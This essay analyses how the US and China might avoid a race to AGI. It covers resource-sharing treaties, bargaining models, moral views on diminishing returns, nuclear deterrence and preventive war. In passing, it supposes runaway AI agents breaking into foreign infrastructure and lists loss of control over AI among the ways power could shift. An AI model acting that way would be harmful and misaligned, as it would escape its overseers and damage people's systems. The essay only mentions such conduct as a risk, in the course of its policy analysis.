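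These difficulties suggest that a limit should come first. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among the conditions that might allow the halt to end. In Plan A, governments hand control of nuclear weapons to AI only once they are very sure that it is aligned, perhaps around 2040, and people continue to decide ordinary policy. Even then, there need not be one consensus system. Astral Codex Ten says that different countries or companies would probably give their AIs different values and let them bargain.

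### Insuring each other before the winner is known

A sharing agreement would let both countries keep developing AI but guarantee each a share of the resulting resources. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each start with 10 units of resources and a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would then control 10,000 units and the loser 1.

Forethought assumes that resources have strongly diminishing returns, so that each government values going from 10 units to 100 as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A government would therefore value an even chance of 1 or 10,000 units only as much as a guaranteed 100. Dividing the 10,000 equally would give each side 5,000, fifty times that guaranteed amount.

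Countries have to agree to share before they know who will win, because a country that knows it has won gains nothing by sharing. Similarly, two households that want to share the cost if either one's house burns down have to agree before a fire, because afterwards the one whose house is intact has no selfish reason to pay.

Both sides can benefit even if the odds are uneven. If the United States has probability *p* of winning, it will accept any guarantee above 10⁴ᵖ units, while China will accept any guarantee above 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾.

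| Chance that the US would win | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Both sides would still prefer an even split to a race as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning. This result depends heavily on how governments are assumed to value resources. A government that valued them in proportion to their amount would demand about 8,000 units to give up an 80% chance of winning. If China valued them the same way, a deal would leave no surplus to divide.

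Delay also shrinks the gain from an agreement. If the odds are even today but will move next year to 90% for one side or the other, the amount to divide will fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side pulls ahead. Forethought shows that, on its assumptions, waiting can never increase the expected gain. The weaker side has more to lose by waiting, so if the stronger side wants to hold out, the weaker side can offer it a larger share to agree now.

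This proof assumes the two governments agree on the odds. If each is 95% sure it would win, each will demand 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division can satisfy both. Inspections might help even before there is a treaty to verify, because they would show each side how strong the other is.

### Keeping the stronger side to its word

One side may later discover that it could take everything. Forethought recognises that sanctions and a bad reputation won't restrain a country that is about to dominate the world.

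In the example above, though, such a country holds 5,000 units under the deal and would fall to 1 if its bid for the whole failed. On the same assumption about value, the bid is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 92%. The weaker side therefore needs only about an 8% chance of defeating an attempted takeover, and doesn't have to match its rival. A rival that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would break the deal if its chance of success were much above 50%.

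Forethought suggests several ways to keep the weaker side able to resist. The two countries could grow at the same rate, watch each other and punish small violations early. This works if each can see the other's strength, if no single violation is decisive, and if both care enough about the future. Plan A includes a similar rule, capping growth at one doubling a year. Astral Codex Ten calculates that without a cap, if two countries started out equal and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be about nine times the size of the second after ten years.

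The countries could also use AI to bind themselves to an agreement. Each might install systems that would retaliate automatically against a violation by the other, or damage its own side if that side cheated. But each would have to verify that the other's systems worked that way, which raises the same difficulty as checking the motives of a joint enforcer.

A more modest treaty would cover only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years and require new talks near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica would be. But both sides might race to be stronger by the time the talks began. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture of these methods could work, but it admits that officials may find the most promising ones too strange to rely on.

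### The case for waiting

Forethought is less concerned about people who regret a deal afterwards, as anyone who buys insurance may, than about people who didn't understand what they were signing. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government that signed away most of space before anyone knew what to do with it could make a similar mistake.

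It would also make that mistake on behalf of other people. Forethought's basic argument for early deals is that the parties gain and nobody else is hurt. That argument is hard to maintain if two countries divide all future resources, since the rest of the world and everyone born later also have a claim to them.

Forethought proposes several safeguards, mostly with private deals in mind. Society could cap the share of future resources that anyone may commit, perhaps at 10%. The parties could agree in advance to cancel the deal if a future AI model concluded that it had been unwise given what they knew when they signed. But a country that lost out would have an incentive to claim that the deal had been unwise even if the country had only been unlucky, so making cancellation easy would defeat the purpose of the insurance.

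A low guaranteed minimum might avoid much of the problem. Suppose a treaty reserved a tenth of all resources for each country and the winner took the remaining 80%. At even odds, each side would value this as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a treaty and 5,000 from an equal split. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding a total loss. The two governments could therefore fix the minimum now and leave most of the division to people who know more, provided they also agreed not to seize the rest in the meantime.

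### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the first two meetings produced agreements on trade and investment, along with one to improve communication about AI risks. The most visible result of the Beijing meeting was a Board of Trade.

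Under the September agreement, the leaders would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The channel could be useful if, for example, runaway American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack. But its value would depend on what counted as an incident and who answered the call.

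According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said in Shenzhen that China and the US should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the leaders had agreed that people should be involved in military decisions. He said both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first statement would rule out a drone that chose its own targets, but the second might not.

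VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. The agreement builds on a November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

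The US and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent insists in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the agreement won't affect the contest for AI supremacy. Trump told the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

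China has also proposed ways to govern AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping launched in October 2023, says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, supports a role for the United Nations, and opposes exclusive blocs and barriers to other countries' progress. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. These proposals respond to a real grievance, because most countries have little say over a technology that a few companies control. They also serve China's interest in ending American chip controls.

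They would widen access to AI and give more countries a voice, but they don't cap training or provide for inspectors in Chinese data centres, and neither does American policy. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would accept an enforced tie because it is losing the race. That is plausible, but Beijing would probably expect more chips in return for letting inspectors in, and Washington has been moving in the opposite direction. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported.

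The hotline and the dialogue resemble the confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues would start with, many steps before a halt. Kokotajlo would have the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which doesn't require trusting Beijing. He would also like the two countries to stay in constant contact, much as American and Soviet staffs did during the Second World War, rather than rely on a single signed text. Regular meetings where officials compare notes on incidents would be a small start, though neither government has yet offered to let the other count its AI chips.

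## How the value of a partial share decides between gamble and deal

A government can sign a treaty and get part of the future with some reliability, or race for a chance at all of it. The better choice depends on how much the part is worth and on what the government thinks of the people who would get the rest. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate these two factors separately.

Let the government's own victory be worth 1 to it, a catastrophe for everyone 0, and the rival's victory *r*. If the government wins the race with probability *p* and the rival wins with probability *q*, racing is worth

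*p* + *qr*.

The remaining probability, 1 − *p* − *q*, is the chance of catastrophe. A deal gives the government a share *s* and the rival everything else. On a linear view, the deal is worth

*s* + *r*(1 − *s*),

because the government also cares, for better or worse, about what the rival does with its part. Let *d* be the chance that the deal fails, and assume pessimistically that the rival then wins.

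Suppose the government has a 50% chance of winning the race, the rival has a 30% chance, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Suppose also that *r* is 0.2, so the government considers a world run by the rival a fifth as good as its own victory. Racing is then worth 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56, and an equal split is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. The government should take the deal if *d* is below 0.10.

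A linear view is not by itself a reason to race. Someone who holds one is indifferent to risk, but this race destroys a fifth of the prize on average, and a deal could save that fifth. In Forethought's example, two governments with linear values had nothing to gain from sharing, but only because that race always had a winner.

Suppose that value grows with the square root of resources, for both the government's share and the rival's. The equal split is then worth √0.5 + 0.2 × √0.5, or about 0.85. Racing is still worth 0.56, because the winner takes everything. The limit on *d* rises to about 0.44, so the government could reasonably sign a treaty that it thought only slightly more likely to hold than to collapse.

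Both limits assume that a failed deal hands victory to the rival. If inspectors caught half of all failures early enough for the government to resume the race at the original odds, a government with a linear view could accept a *d* of up to 18%. But a treaty may not remove all the danger. If a 10% chance of catastrophe remained, the equal split would be worth 0.54 on the linear view, slightly less than racing, but still about 0.76 on the square-root view.

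### The range of acceptable deals

In political science, the "bargaining range" is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) argues that such settlements usually exist, because both sides can avoid the losses of fighting by dividing whatever they are fighting over. This contradicts the common belief that rational states sometimes fight because no such settlement exists. In a race to AGI, the chance of catastrophe has the same effect as the losses of fighting.

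Suppose the rival's values mirror the government's: it values its own victory at 1 and the government's at *r*. If *c* is the chance of catastrophe, the width of the bargaining range on a linear view is

*c* × (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*).

With the same odds as before, this gives:

| Value of the other side's victory (*r*) | Least the government would accept | Least the rival would accept | Width of the range |
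|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 10% | 60 points |
| 0.2 | 45% | 25% | 30 points |
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| −0.5 | 56.7% | 36.7% | 6.7 points |
| −1 | 60% | 40% | none |

When neither side cares what the other does with its share, the width of the range equals the chance of catastrophe. Goodwill widens the range quickly because each side gets some value from what it gives up. Hostility narrows it until it disappears at *r* = −1.

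The curvature of the value function matters about as much. If *r* is 0.2 and both sides value resources linearly, both would accept any split that gives the government between 45% and 75%. If value rises with the square root of resources, that range widens to about 14% to 96%. If value is convex and rises with the square of resources, the government would demand at least 74% and the rival at least 61%, so no split could satisfy both.

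Two governments with convex values could still do better than racing by drawing lots for everything. If the government had a 60% chance of winning and the rival 40%, the draw would be worth 0.68 to the government and 0.52 to the rival, compared with 0.56 and 0.40 for the race. Convex value therefore rules out sharing, but not every peaceful agreement. However, the loser would have to hand over everything without a fight, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing doing that.

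Fearon thought the bargaining range could disappear if the disputed good couldn't be divided. Powell (2006) disagrees and attributes this to a commitment problem, which any deal about AGI already faces because a side whose power is growing fast can't credibly promise not to use it. The model represents this problem as a high *d*.

The two sides may also value partial shares differently. If the government's value is linear in its share and the rival's follows the square root of its share, deals acceptable to both would give the government between 45% and 96%, because the rival would accept as little as 4%. A state that badly needs security can get a poor deal if the other side knows about that need.

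But the difference can also help both of them. In an example from Forethought, two people will each have 100 units of resources if times are good and 10 if times are bad, with equal probability. Annie values resources in proportion to their amount, and Bob values them logarithmically, so each doubling is worth the same to him. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if times are good and that she will pay him 8 if times are bad. Her expected resources rise from 55 to 66, and the guaranteed amount that Bob would value equally to his prospects rises from 31.6 to 35.5. Two governments could similarly agree to give the more cautious one a larger guaranteed minimum and the other a larger share of any growth beyond that.

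The odds of the race are fixed in the model, though hostility probably affects them too. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams that can each skimp on safety to finish first. They find that more enmity between the teams can make disaster more likely, especially if success depends more on taking risks than on skill. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) also includes enmity among the factors that can lead two states to cut corners on safety. A government that despises its rival may therefore face both a more dangerous race and fewer deals that could prevent it.

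For example, if *r* fell from 0.2 to −0.5 and the chance of catastrophe doubled to 40%, the range would still shrink from 30 points to about 13. Each side would have more danger to avoid but would get much less satisfaction from avoiding it.

### When the rival's share does harm

At *r* = −1, the government considers the rival's victory as bad as its own victory is good. The linear race is then worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and an equal split is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the government should race.

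If the rival feels the same way, the game is zero-sum, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. A 60–40 split would prevent the catastrophe but be worth 0.2 to the government and −0.2 to the rival, which is what they already expect from the race. Avoiding catastrophe leaves more resources for both, but each considers the other's resources as harmful as its own are beneficial. If *r* were below −1 for both, each would rather see everything destroyed than split it equally.

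With a rival this hated, it matters a great deal how harm grows with the rival's share. Here is the value of an equal split at *r* = −1 under different assumptions, compared with 0.20 for racing:

| | Harm grows with the square root of the rival's share | Harm grows in proportion | Harm grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own benefit is linear | −0.21 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Own benefit grows with the square root | 0 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

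Moving from a linear benefit to a square-root one adds about 0.21 to the value of the split, while moving from the left column to the right column adds about 0.46. A government that considers diminishing returns to its own share but not how harm scales therefore overlooks the larger effect.

People who fear a rival differ on this without always noticing. Someone who fears a single worldwide dictatorship, as Amodei does, may think that most of the harm comes from the rival's last steps to total power, when no outside power is left to resist it. That view fits the right-hand column and favours a secure division. But to someone who hates that the regime mistreats anyone at all, it may already seem intolerable with a tenth of the world's resources.

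Reliability also matters more here, because the government now loses so much if a deal fails. Even in the most favourable case in the table, the government should sign only if the chance of failure is below about 18%. If its own benefit is linear and harm grows with the square, the limit is 4%.

### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

In a talk in London, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argued that advanced AI could make fighting over resources look foolish. He imagined two parties who each hold half of everything. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other ends up with 15% of the original total, less than a third of what it started with. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, the party left with 10% still has 200 times what it started with.

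A reasonable division would therefore leave everyone far better off, while grabbing more would add little and risk conflict. Drexler calls this region of large gains for all parties "Paretotopia", after the Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. He thinks even very unequal outcomes might be acceptable, such as one where billionaires remain the richest and build starships while the global poor have orbital spacecraft.

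He assumes logarithmic value "for illustrative purposes", and *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a written version of the argument, makes the same assumption. On a logarithmic scale, going from 50% to 90% of the total is worth the same whether the total has grown by half or a thousandfold, because in both cases the party's resources increase by a factor of 1.8. But growth makes the fair share more valuable, so a party that fights has more to lose.

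Suppose a failed grab leaves a party with what it had before the growth. After 50% growth, trying for 90% instead of accepting half is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 59%. After thousandfold growth, the chance of failure must be below about 8%. These limits would be lower if a failed grab could also start a war that left the party poorer than it is today. This supports Drexler's conclusion that the gains from grabbing everything become negative once a party allows for the risk, provided the risk is not very small. A government that is 95% sure of success would still have a reason to grab.

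The article also gives a reason for restraint that a logarithmic value function doesn't capture. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would usually care more about doubling that than about whether a windfall is $100 million or $200 million. Under a strictly logarithmic function, the two doublings matter equally. If people's values flatten out faster than a logarithm at great wealth, the temptation to grab everything does shrink as the total grows.

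The case for a deal depends on governments making one decision that covers the whole expansion. A thousandfold increase is about 17 successive increases of 50%. If governments bargain over each one separately, they face the same temptation to gamble 17 times, and the winner of an early round may be stronger in the next. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that a series of small decisions differs from one decision about a transformation. At the historical growth rate of about 3.5% a year, a thousandfold increase would take two centuries, far longer than any government plans for. AI would have to shorten this to a period that officials do plan for, and they would have to believe beforehand that it would.

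In 2018, Drexler thought that policymakers didn't believe in the technologies he considered realistic. He wanted researchers to work out acceptable policies and draft agreements in advance, through informal talks between countries, so that officials would have something ready when events changed their minds. He hoped that by then a fight over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd. It might, but governments also value those waters for their military position and as a matter of national pride, and a larger economy doesn't make that territory less scarce.

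The article concedes part of this. Greater wealth can soften competition for status somewhat, since everyone can live well even if some people remain much richer, but the desire for power over other people remains a problem. The article also asserts that countries with unequal resources could still be secure against each other, but doesn't argue this in detail. If they couldn't, the party with 10% might lose it, and the logarithm would be applied to wealth that party couldn't keep. The result in Forethought's example of the race between the United States and China also depends heavily on what the loser keeps. If the loser kept 10 units instead of 1, an even chance of winning would be worth a guaranteed 316 units instead of 100. If it kept only a hundredth of a unit, the gamble would be worth 10.

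### Which moral views have diminishing returns

A logarithmic utility function may suit citizens' self-interest, but it is harder to defend as an impartial measure of how well the future goes. A second galaxy would do little for a person who already has one, but it could be home to other people whose lives matter just as much.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether moral views have diminishing returns. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which about a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free and peaceful lives with very little suffering. If it stays within the solar system, it uses one star out of the 10²² or so that humanity could affect. On a linear view, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of this utopia.

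Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this kind of conclusion a reason to think that value has a ceiling. In *Better Futures*, the collection that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) adds that someone can accept the linear ranking and still refuse the gamble, because a moral rule against fanatical gambles might override a judgement about which prospect is more valuable. Convex views are worse in this respect, because people who held them would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster.

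Whether a ceiling on value helps the case for settlement depends on what it applies to. The most natural version limits the value of the whole universe. But the universe may be enormous or infinite, and it probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity would add only a tiny fraction to the total. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a small interval. Suppose value is proportional to the square root of all the good in the universe, and other civilisations already have 100 times as much good as humanity could add. Half of humanity's resources would then be worth 50.06% as much as all of them, compared with 71% if humanity were alone. An official with this view should therefore bargain almost exactly like someone with a linear view.

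Returns diminish strongly only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough to reach. Oddly, someone with such a view can prefer one option to another even if the other gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance. Someone who chose this way would be accepting worse prospects for the universe in exchange for the satisfaction of knowing that humanity had made the difference.

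The view also needs a way to combine good and bad things. One method, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call joint aggregation, subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the ceiling to the result. The other, separate aggregation, applies a curve to the good and the bad individually and then adds the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a world with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one with 5 units of good and nothing bad.

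Suppose *x* units are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), and that bad things count negatively on the same scale. Joint aggregation gives the mixed world 9/10 and the smaller, purely good world 5/6, so the mixed world is better. Separate aggregation gives the mixed world 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and the purely good world still 5/6, so the purely good world is much better.

On a separate view with a low ceiling, a tiny amount of evil can greatly reduce a future's value. If one star system's worth of good is halfway to the upper limit, then one star system's worth of evil is halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation that filled all 10²² stars and used one of them badly would lose half of the achievable value. Many people think that the worst futures are much worse than the best are good, or that there is no limit to how bad things can get. In either case, even less evil would cause the same loss.

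If the rival would allow atrocities in its half, nearly as much harm may occur there as if the rival had won everything. At *r* = −1, with both limits nearly reached, an equal split in the model is worth about 0 and racing is worth 0.2. But if a treaty could keep atrocities out of both halves, the split would be worth almost 1. A negotiator with this view should therefore care much more about a reliable ban on slavery or torture than about whether their side gets 40% or 60%.

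Under joint aggregation, a future can contain some evil and still be very good, but a small change in the balance can be decisive. Suppose a tenth of all resources, used well, is enough to reach the ceiling, and each unit the rival controls cancels one unit of the government's. A 50–50 split then has no net value, while a 55–45 split leaves a net tenth and reaches the ceiling. Negotiators would have strong reason to fight over those five percentage points. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale tipping" and count it against the view. They also warn that people who hold the view may favour extinction if very bad futures can be much worse than the best ones are good. In one of their illustrations, the best future counts as 1 and the worst as −10,000, so a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst cancels out the value of a guaranteed best future.

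They conclude that most plausible views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. The only clear exceptions are views that put a low ceiling on humanity's contribution and aggregate goods and bads jointly, and they find those views implausible. Concavity has slightly wider support than this suggests, because a treaty only has to be better than a race, not close to perfect. Views that aggregate goods and bads separately also favour sharing, as long as the rival's half is close to harmless. But the claim that half the universe is almost as good as all of it, from an impartial point of view, relies on a fairly specific and contested theory.

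Returns may also diminish for another reason. MacAskill notes that a classical utilitarian, who wants to maximise total happiness, might care most about the chance of producing infinite value. They would try the most promising methods first, so the first half of the resources would raise that chance much more than the second half. This is highly speculative, and both halves would still have to go towards a very unusual goal.

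Moral uncertainty doesn't settle the matter either. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one:

| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

They consider someone who divides their confidence equally between an unbounded view, a view bounded above and below, and a view bounded only above. The simplest method is to assume that all three agree on how much is at stake between extinction and the best future, and average them. This strongly favours the cautious option. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Strangely, this method implies that someone who heard the news should have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices about outcomes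 of a fixed size.

If each view instead has a similar overall influence, after adjusting for how widely its values vary across possible futures, the cautious option is slightly better. If the views are compared in pairs, based on what they seem to have in common, the ambitious option is far better. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion, but they think unbounded views should have more influence when every option is better than extinction. Someone unsure about value curvature therefore can't justify a settlement just by averaging across the views.

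People with linear views may have a better reason to favour a deal. They care about how well people use resources as well as who controls them, and the best uses may be many times better than ordinary ones. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives, the future will probably achieve less than 10% of what it could. On his figures, raising this from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating a 20% risk of catastrophe. If a shared future were even slightly better at finding and correcting mistakes, that could matter more than anything in the model about shares. Forethought suggests it might be, because two systems allow comparison and competition, while a single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone. But a treaty that removed the 20% risk and lowered the quality of the future from 10% to 7% would do more harm than good.

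### What leaders want for themselves

The leaders who sign treaties may not share their citizens' diminishing returns, let alone an impartial observer's values. Even selfish wants can be linear, as when a collector values each additional galaxy as much as the last. Forethought expects people who become much richer to satisfy their modest wants first and spend the rest on whatever they never get enough of. A leader who would be content with half of today's world might therefore value galaxies linearly when dividing them.

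Assuming that this insatiable part is altruistic would be optimistic. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Most of them have not yet turned to impartial causes, even though their ordinary wants must be nearly satisfied.

Leaders also have careers to protect. *The puzzle of war*, a summary of why states fight when a bargain would serve both better, includes cases in which domestic incentives lead individually rational members of an elite to produce an irrational result for their country. Suppose a president would lose office after signing an equal split but become a national hero after winning the race. If the president cares only about staying in power, the deal is worth 0 and the race is worth 0.5, even though the deal is better for citizens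 with square-root values. The summary also lists honour, hatred, sacred values and a taste for risk among the reasons a leader might rationally prefer war.

Some leaders may be easier to satisfy than their citizens. A ruling party that mainly wants to stay in power at home may need only enough resources to be secure there. The value it places on resources would rise steeply up to that point and then level off. If each side felt secure with 20% of the world's resources, they could choose from a wide range of deals, but if each needed 60%, no deal would work, however quickly their returns diminished after that. How well the AI available to each side can defend a smaller power against a larger one may therefore affect the bargaining range as much as either side's moral views.

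## Whether a decisive lead can be won, and what the attempt risks

A smaller power is safe from a larger one only if the larger one can't turn its lead in AI into a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody has tried this yet, so the evidence comes from forecasts about AI research, the history of other weapons, and game theory.

### From a lead in AI to a lead in power

Delaney describes the usual route to a decisive lead, which begins when one side automates AI research and its small lead grows. He thinks this process could go a long way because chip production and algorithms have room to improve by many orders of magnitude. The leader then uses its AI to interfere with its rivals' projects and builds up an economic, then an industrial, and eventually a military advantage. It might also invent entirely new weapons.

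A cyberattack could be a faster way to win a decisive lead. According to The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee that AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so thorough that the victim couldn't hit back with a cyberattack of its own. The victim might still have missiles to retaliate with.

CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and the political effects of these changes. Loss of control would probably hurt the state that built the AGI, and the political effects might too.

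These routes would take very different amounts of time. A cyberattack could be over in hours, while even very fast industrial growth would take years, during which a rival could copy what worked. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. That advice makes sense only if the country that lost the race would have time to recover.

### What nuclear weapons and slow adoption do to a lead

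To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. In Perry World House and RAND's collection, Fearon doubts that AGI could provide either. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, and the attacker could never rehearse it.

If the attacker must disable 200 weapons and has a 99% chance of disabling each one, it has only a 13% chance of disabling them all, assuming the attempts are independent. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because one flaw in a command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon answers that states can isolate their command systems more thoroughly from other networks. He also points out that cutting communications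 only gives the attacker more time, so it would still have to destroy the weapons.

A state that feared a rival's perfect missile defence could deliver its bombs in other ways. It could smuggle them into the rival's cities in advance, or release uncrewed undersea vehicles carrying them near the rival's ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

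Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he admits. It fails if AI can control the minds of the people who command nuclear weapons, and it depends on the weaker state having time to adapt. A nuclear arsenal also gives less protection to territory that a state doesn't consider vital. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a rival seize such territory, and he worries that it could help a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

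A state could also fall hopelessly behind without being invaded. If the American economy grew a thousandfold and expanded into space while China's stood still, China's missiles would still keep its government safe at home. But to stop that growth, China would have to threaten nuclear war, and the threat would be hard to believe. So nuclear weapons may guarantee the loser security at home, but not a large share of the future.

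Slow adoption is a separate obstacle. An AGI might design an excellent drone swarm, but a country would still need factories, supply chains, trained units and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. RAND (2026) describes competition in AI as a pentathlon, in which the race to build AGI is one event and the races to adopt AI in the military and the economy are others. It adds that AI's value depends on what remains after losses from accidents and misuse. A country that came second but had fewer accidents might therefore end up stronger. Adoption will be less of an obstacle, however, if AI systems can also run the factories and make the decisions.

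Governments also tend to fight limited wars. The United States was vastly richer and better armed than the Taliban, but it left Afghanistan in 2021 after 20 years because it wasn't willing to do whatever victory would have required. A country with superintelligence might show similar restraint. That possibility would do little to reassure a rival that fears for its survival, especially since AI-controlled forces would reduce deaths among the attacker's own soldiers, one of the main harms an attacker suffers in war.

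### How far ahead the United States is

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in 2025 that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which it equated with a lead of one to two years. Chinese models have stayed closer than that. ChinaTalk estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be about twice as far behind without American work to follow. This suggests that following American work closes about half of the gap that the shortage of chips creates.

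The lead in chips depends heavily on American policy. Astral Codex Ten cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the United States also allowed large sales of advanced chips, it would add only about twice as much as China. Trump's decision to allow sales of H200 chips was a step in that direction.

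China has the advantage in most kinds of advanced manufacturing. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting somewhat weaker models for about ten years while its chip industry catches up, and using those models in robots, drones and factories. If adoption is the hard part, China could win this way without ever having the best model. But the strategy could be a disastrous mistake if automated research produces a sudden leap in capability.

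Astral Codex Ten infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because they would otherwise worry more about being a year or two behind. The head of DeepSeek is an exception. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a government that believed in superintelligence but couldn't get enough chips might choose the same strategy. CNAS sees Beijing's interest in AGI growing but thinks AGI might never become the main goal of China's AI community.

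A lead of six or seven months could matter very little or a great deal, depending on how fast each country's research moves. If progress continues at its old pace, China will match today's American models within the year. If American research speeds up tenfold and China's doesn't, the same lead will amount to years of progress at the old pace. Amodei's report that AI is already speeding up its own development makes the second case more plausible, but he didn't claim a speedup close to tenfold.

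### Why a rival might strike early

The commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise restraint, can lead to war even if both sides would prefer a deal.

Suppose China thinks it has a 50% chance of winning a war now, and that the fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.2 on a scale where control of everything is worth 1. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Suppose also that in two years the United States will be too strong to resist, and that those two years account for a tenth of everything at stake. Even if the United States gave China everything during those two years, and China could then expect 5% of the rest, peace would be worth only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so China would do better to attack.

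The United States would gladly promise China 40% forever to avoid a war, and China would accept if it believed the promise. But in two years the United States would have no reason to keep it.

Nuclear weapons reduce the incentive to attack early in two ways. If they raised the losses from war to 0.45, attacking would be worth only 0.05. And if China's arsenal guaranteed it 30% of the future even after the United States pulled ahead, peace would be worth 0.37, more than war was originally worth. Fearon's argument therefore implies that an early attack is less likely and that the lead is less valuable.

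Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war. They think the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

This is a problem for the dominance strategy because it suggests that winning the race may not end the danger. A state that has AGI may expect to lose little by attacking, and it would lose an enormous advantage if its rival caught up. If the United States won the race, it would have to persuade China to stop, stop it by force, or let it catch up.

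RAND's version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* lists four factors that affect the danger of such an attack: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the paper finds that the odds of attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover. If AI spreads slowly, a lagging state has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

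Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling officials how powerful AGI could be might make them take its dangers more seriously, but it might also make them more willing to start a war over it. Aschenbrenner's warnings to American officials have this drawback, and Chinese officials can read them too.

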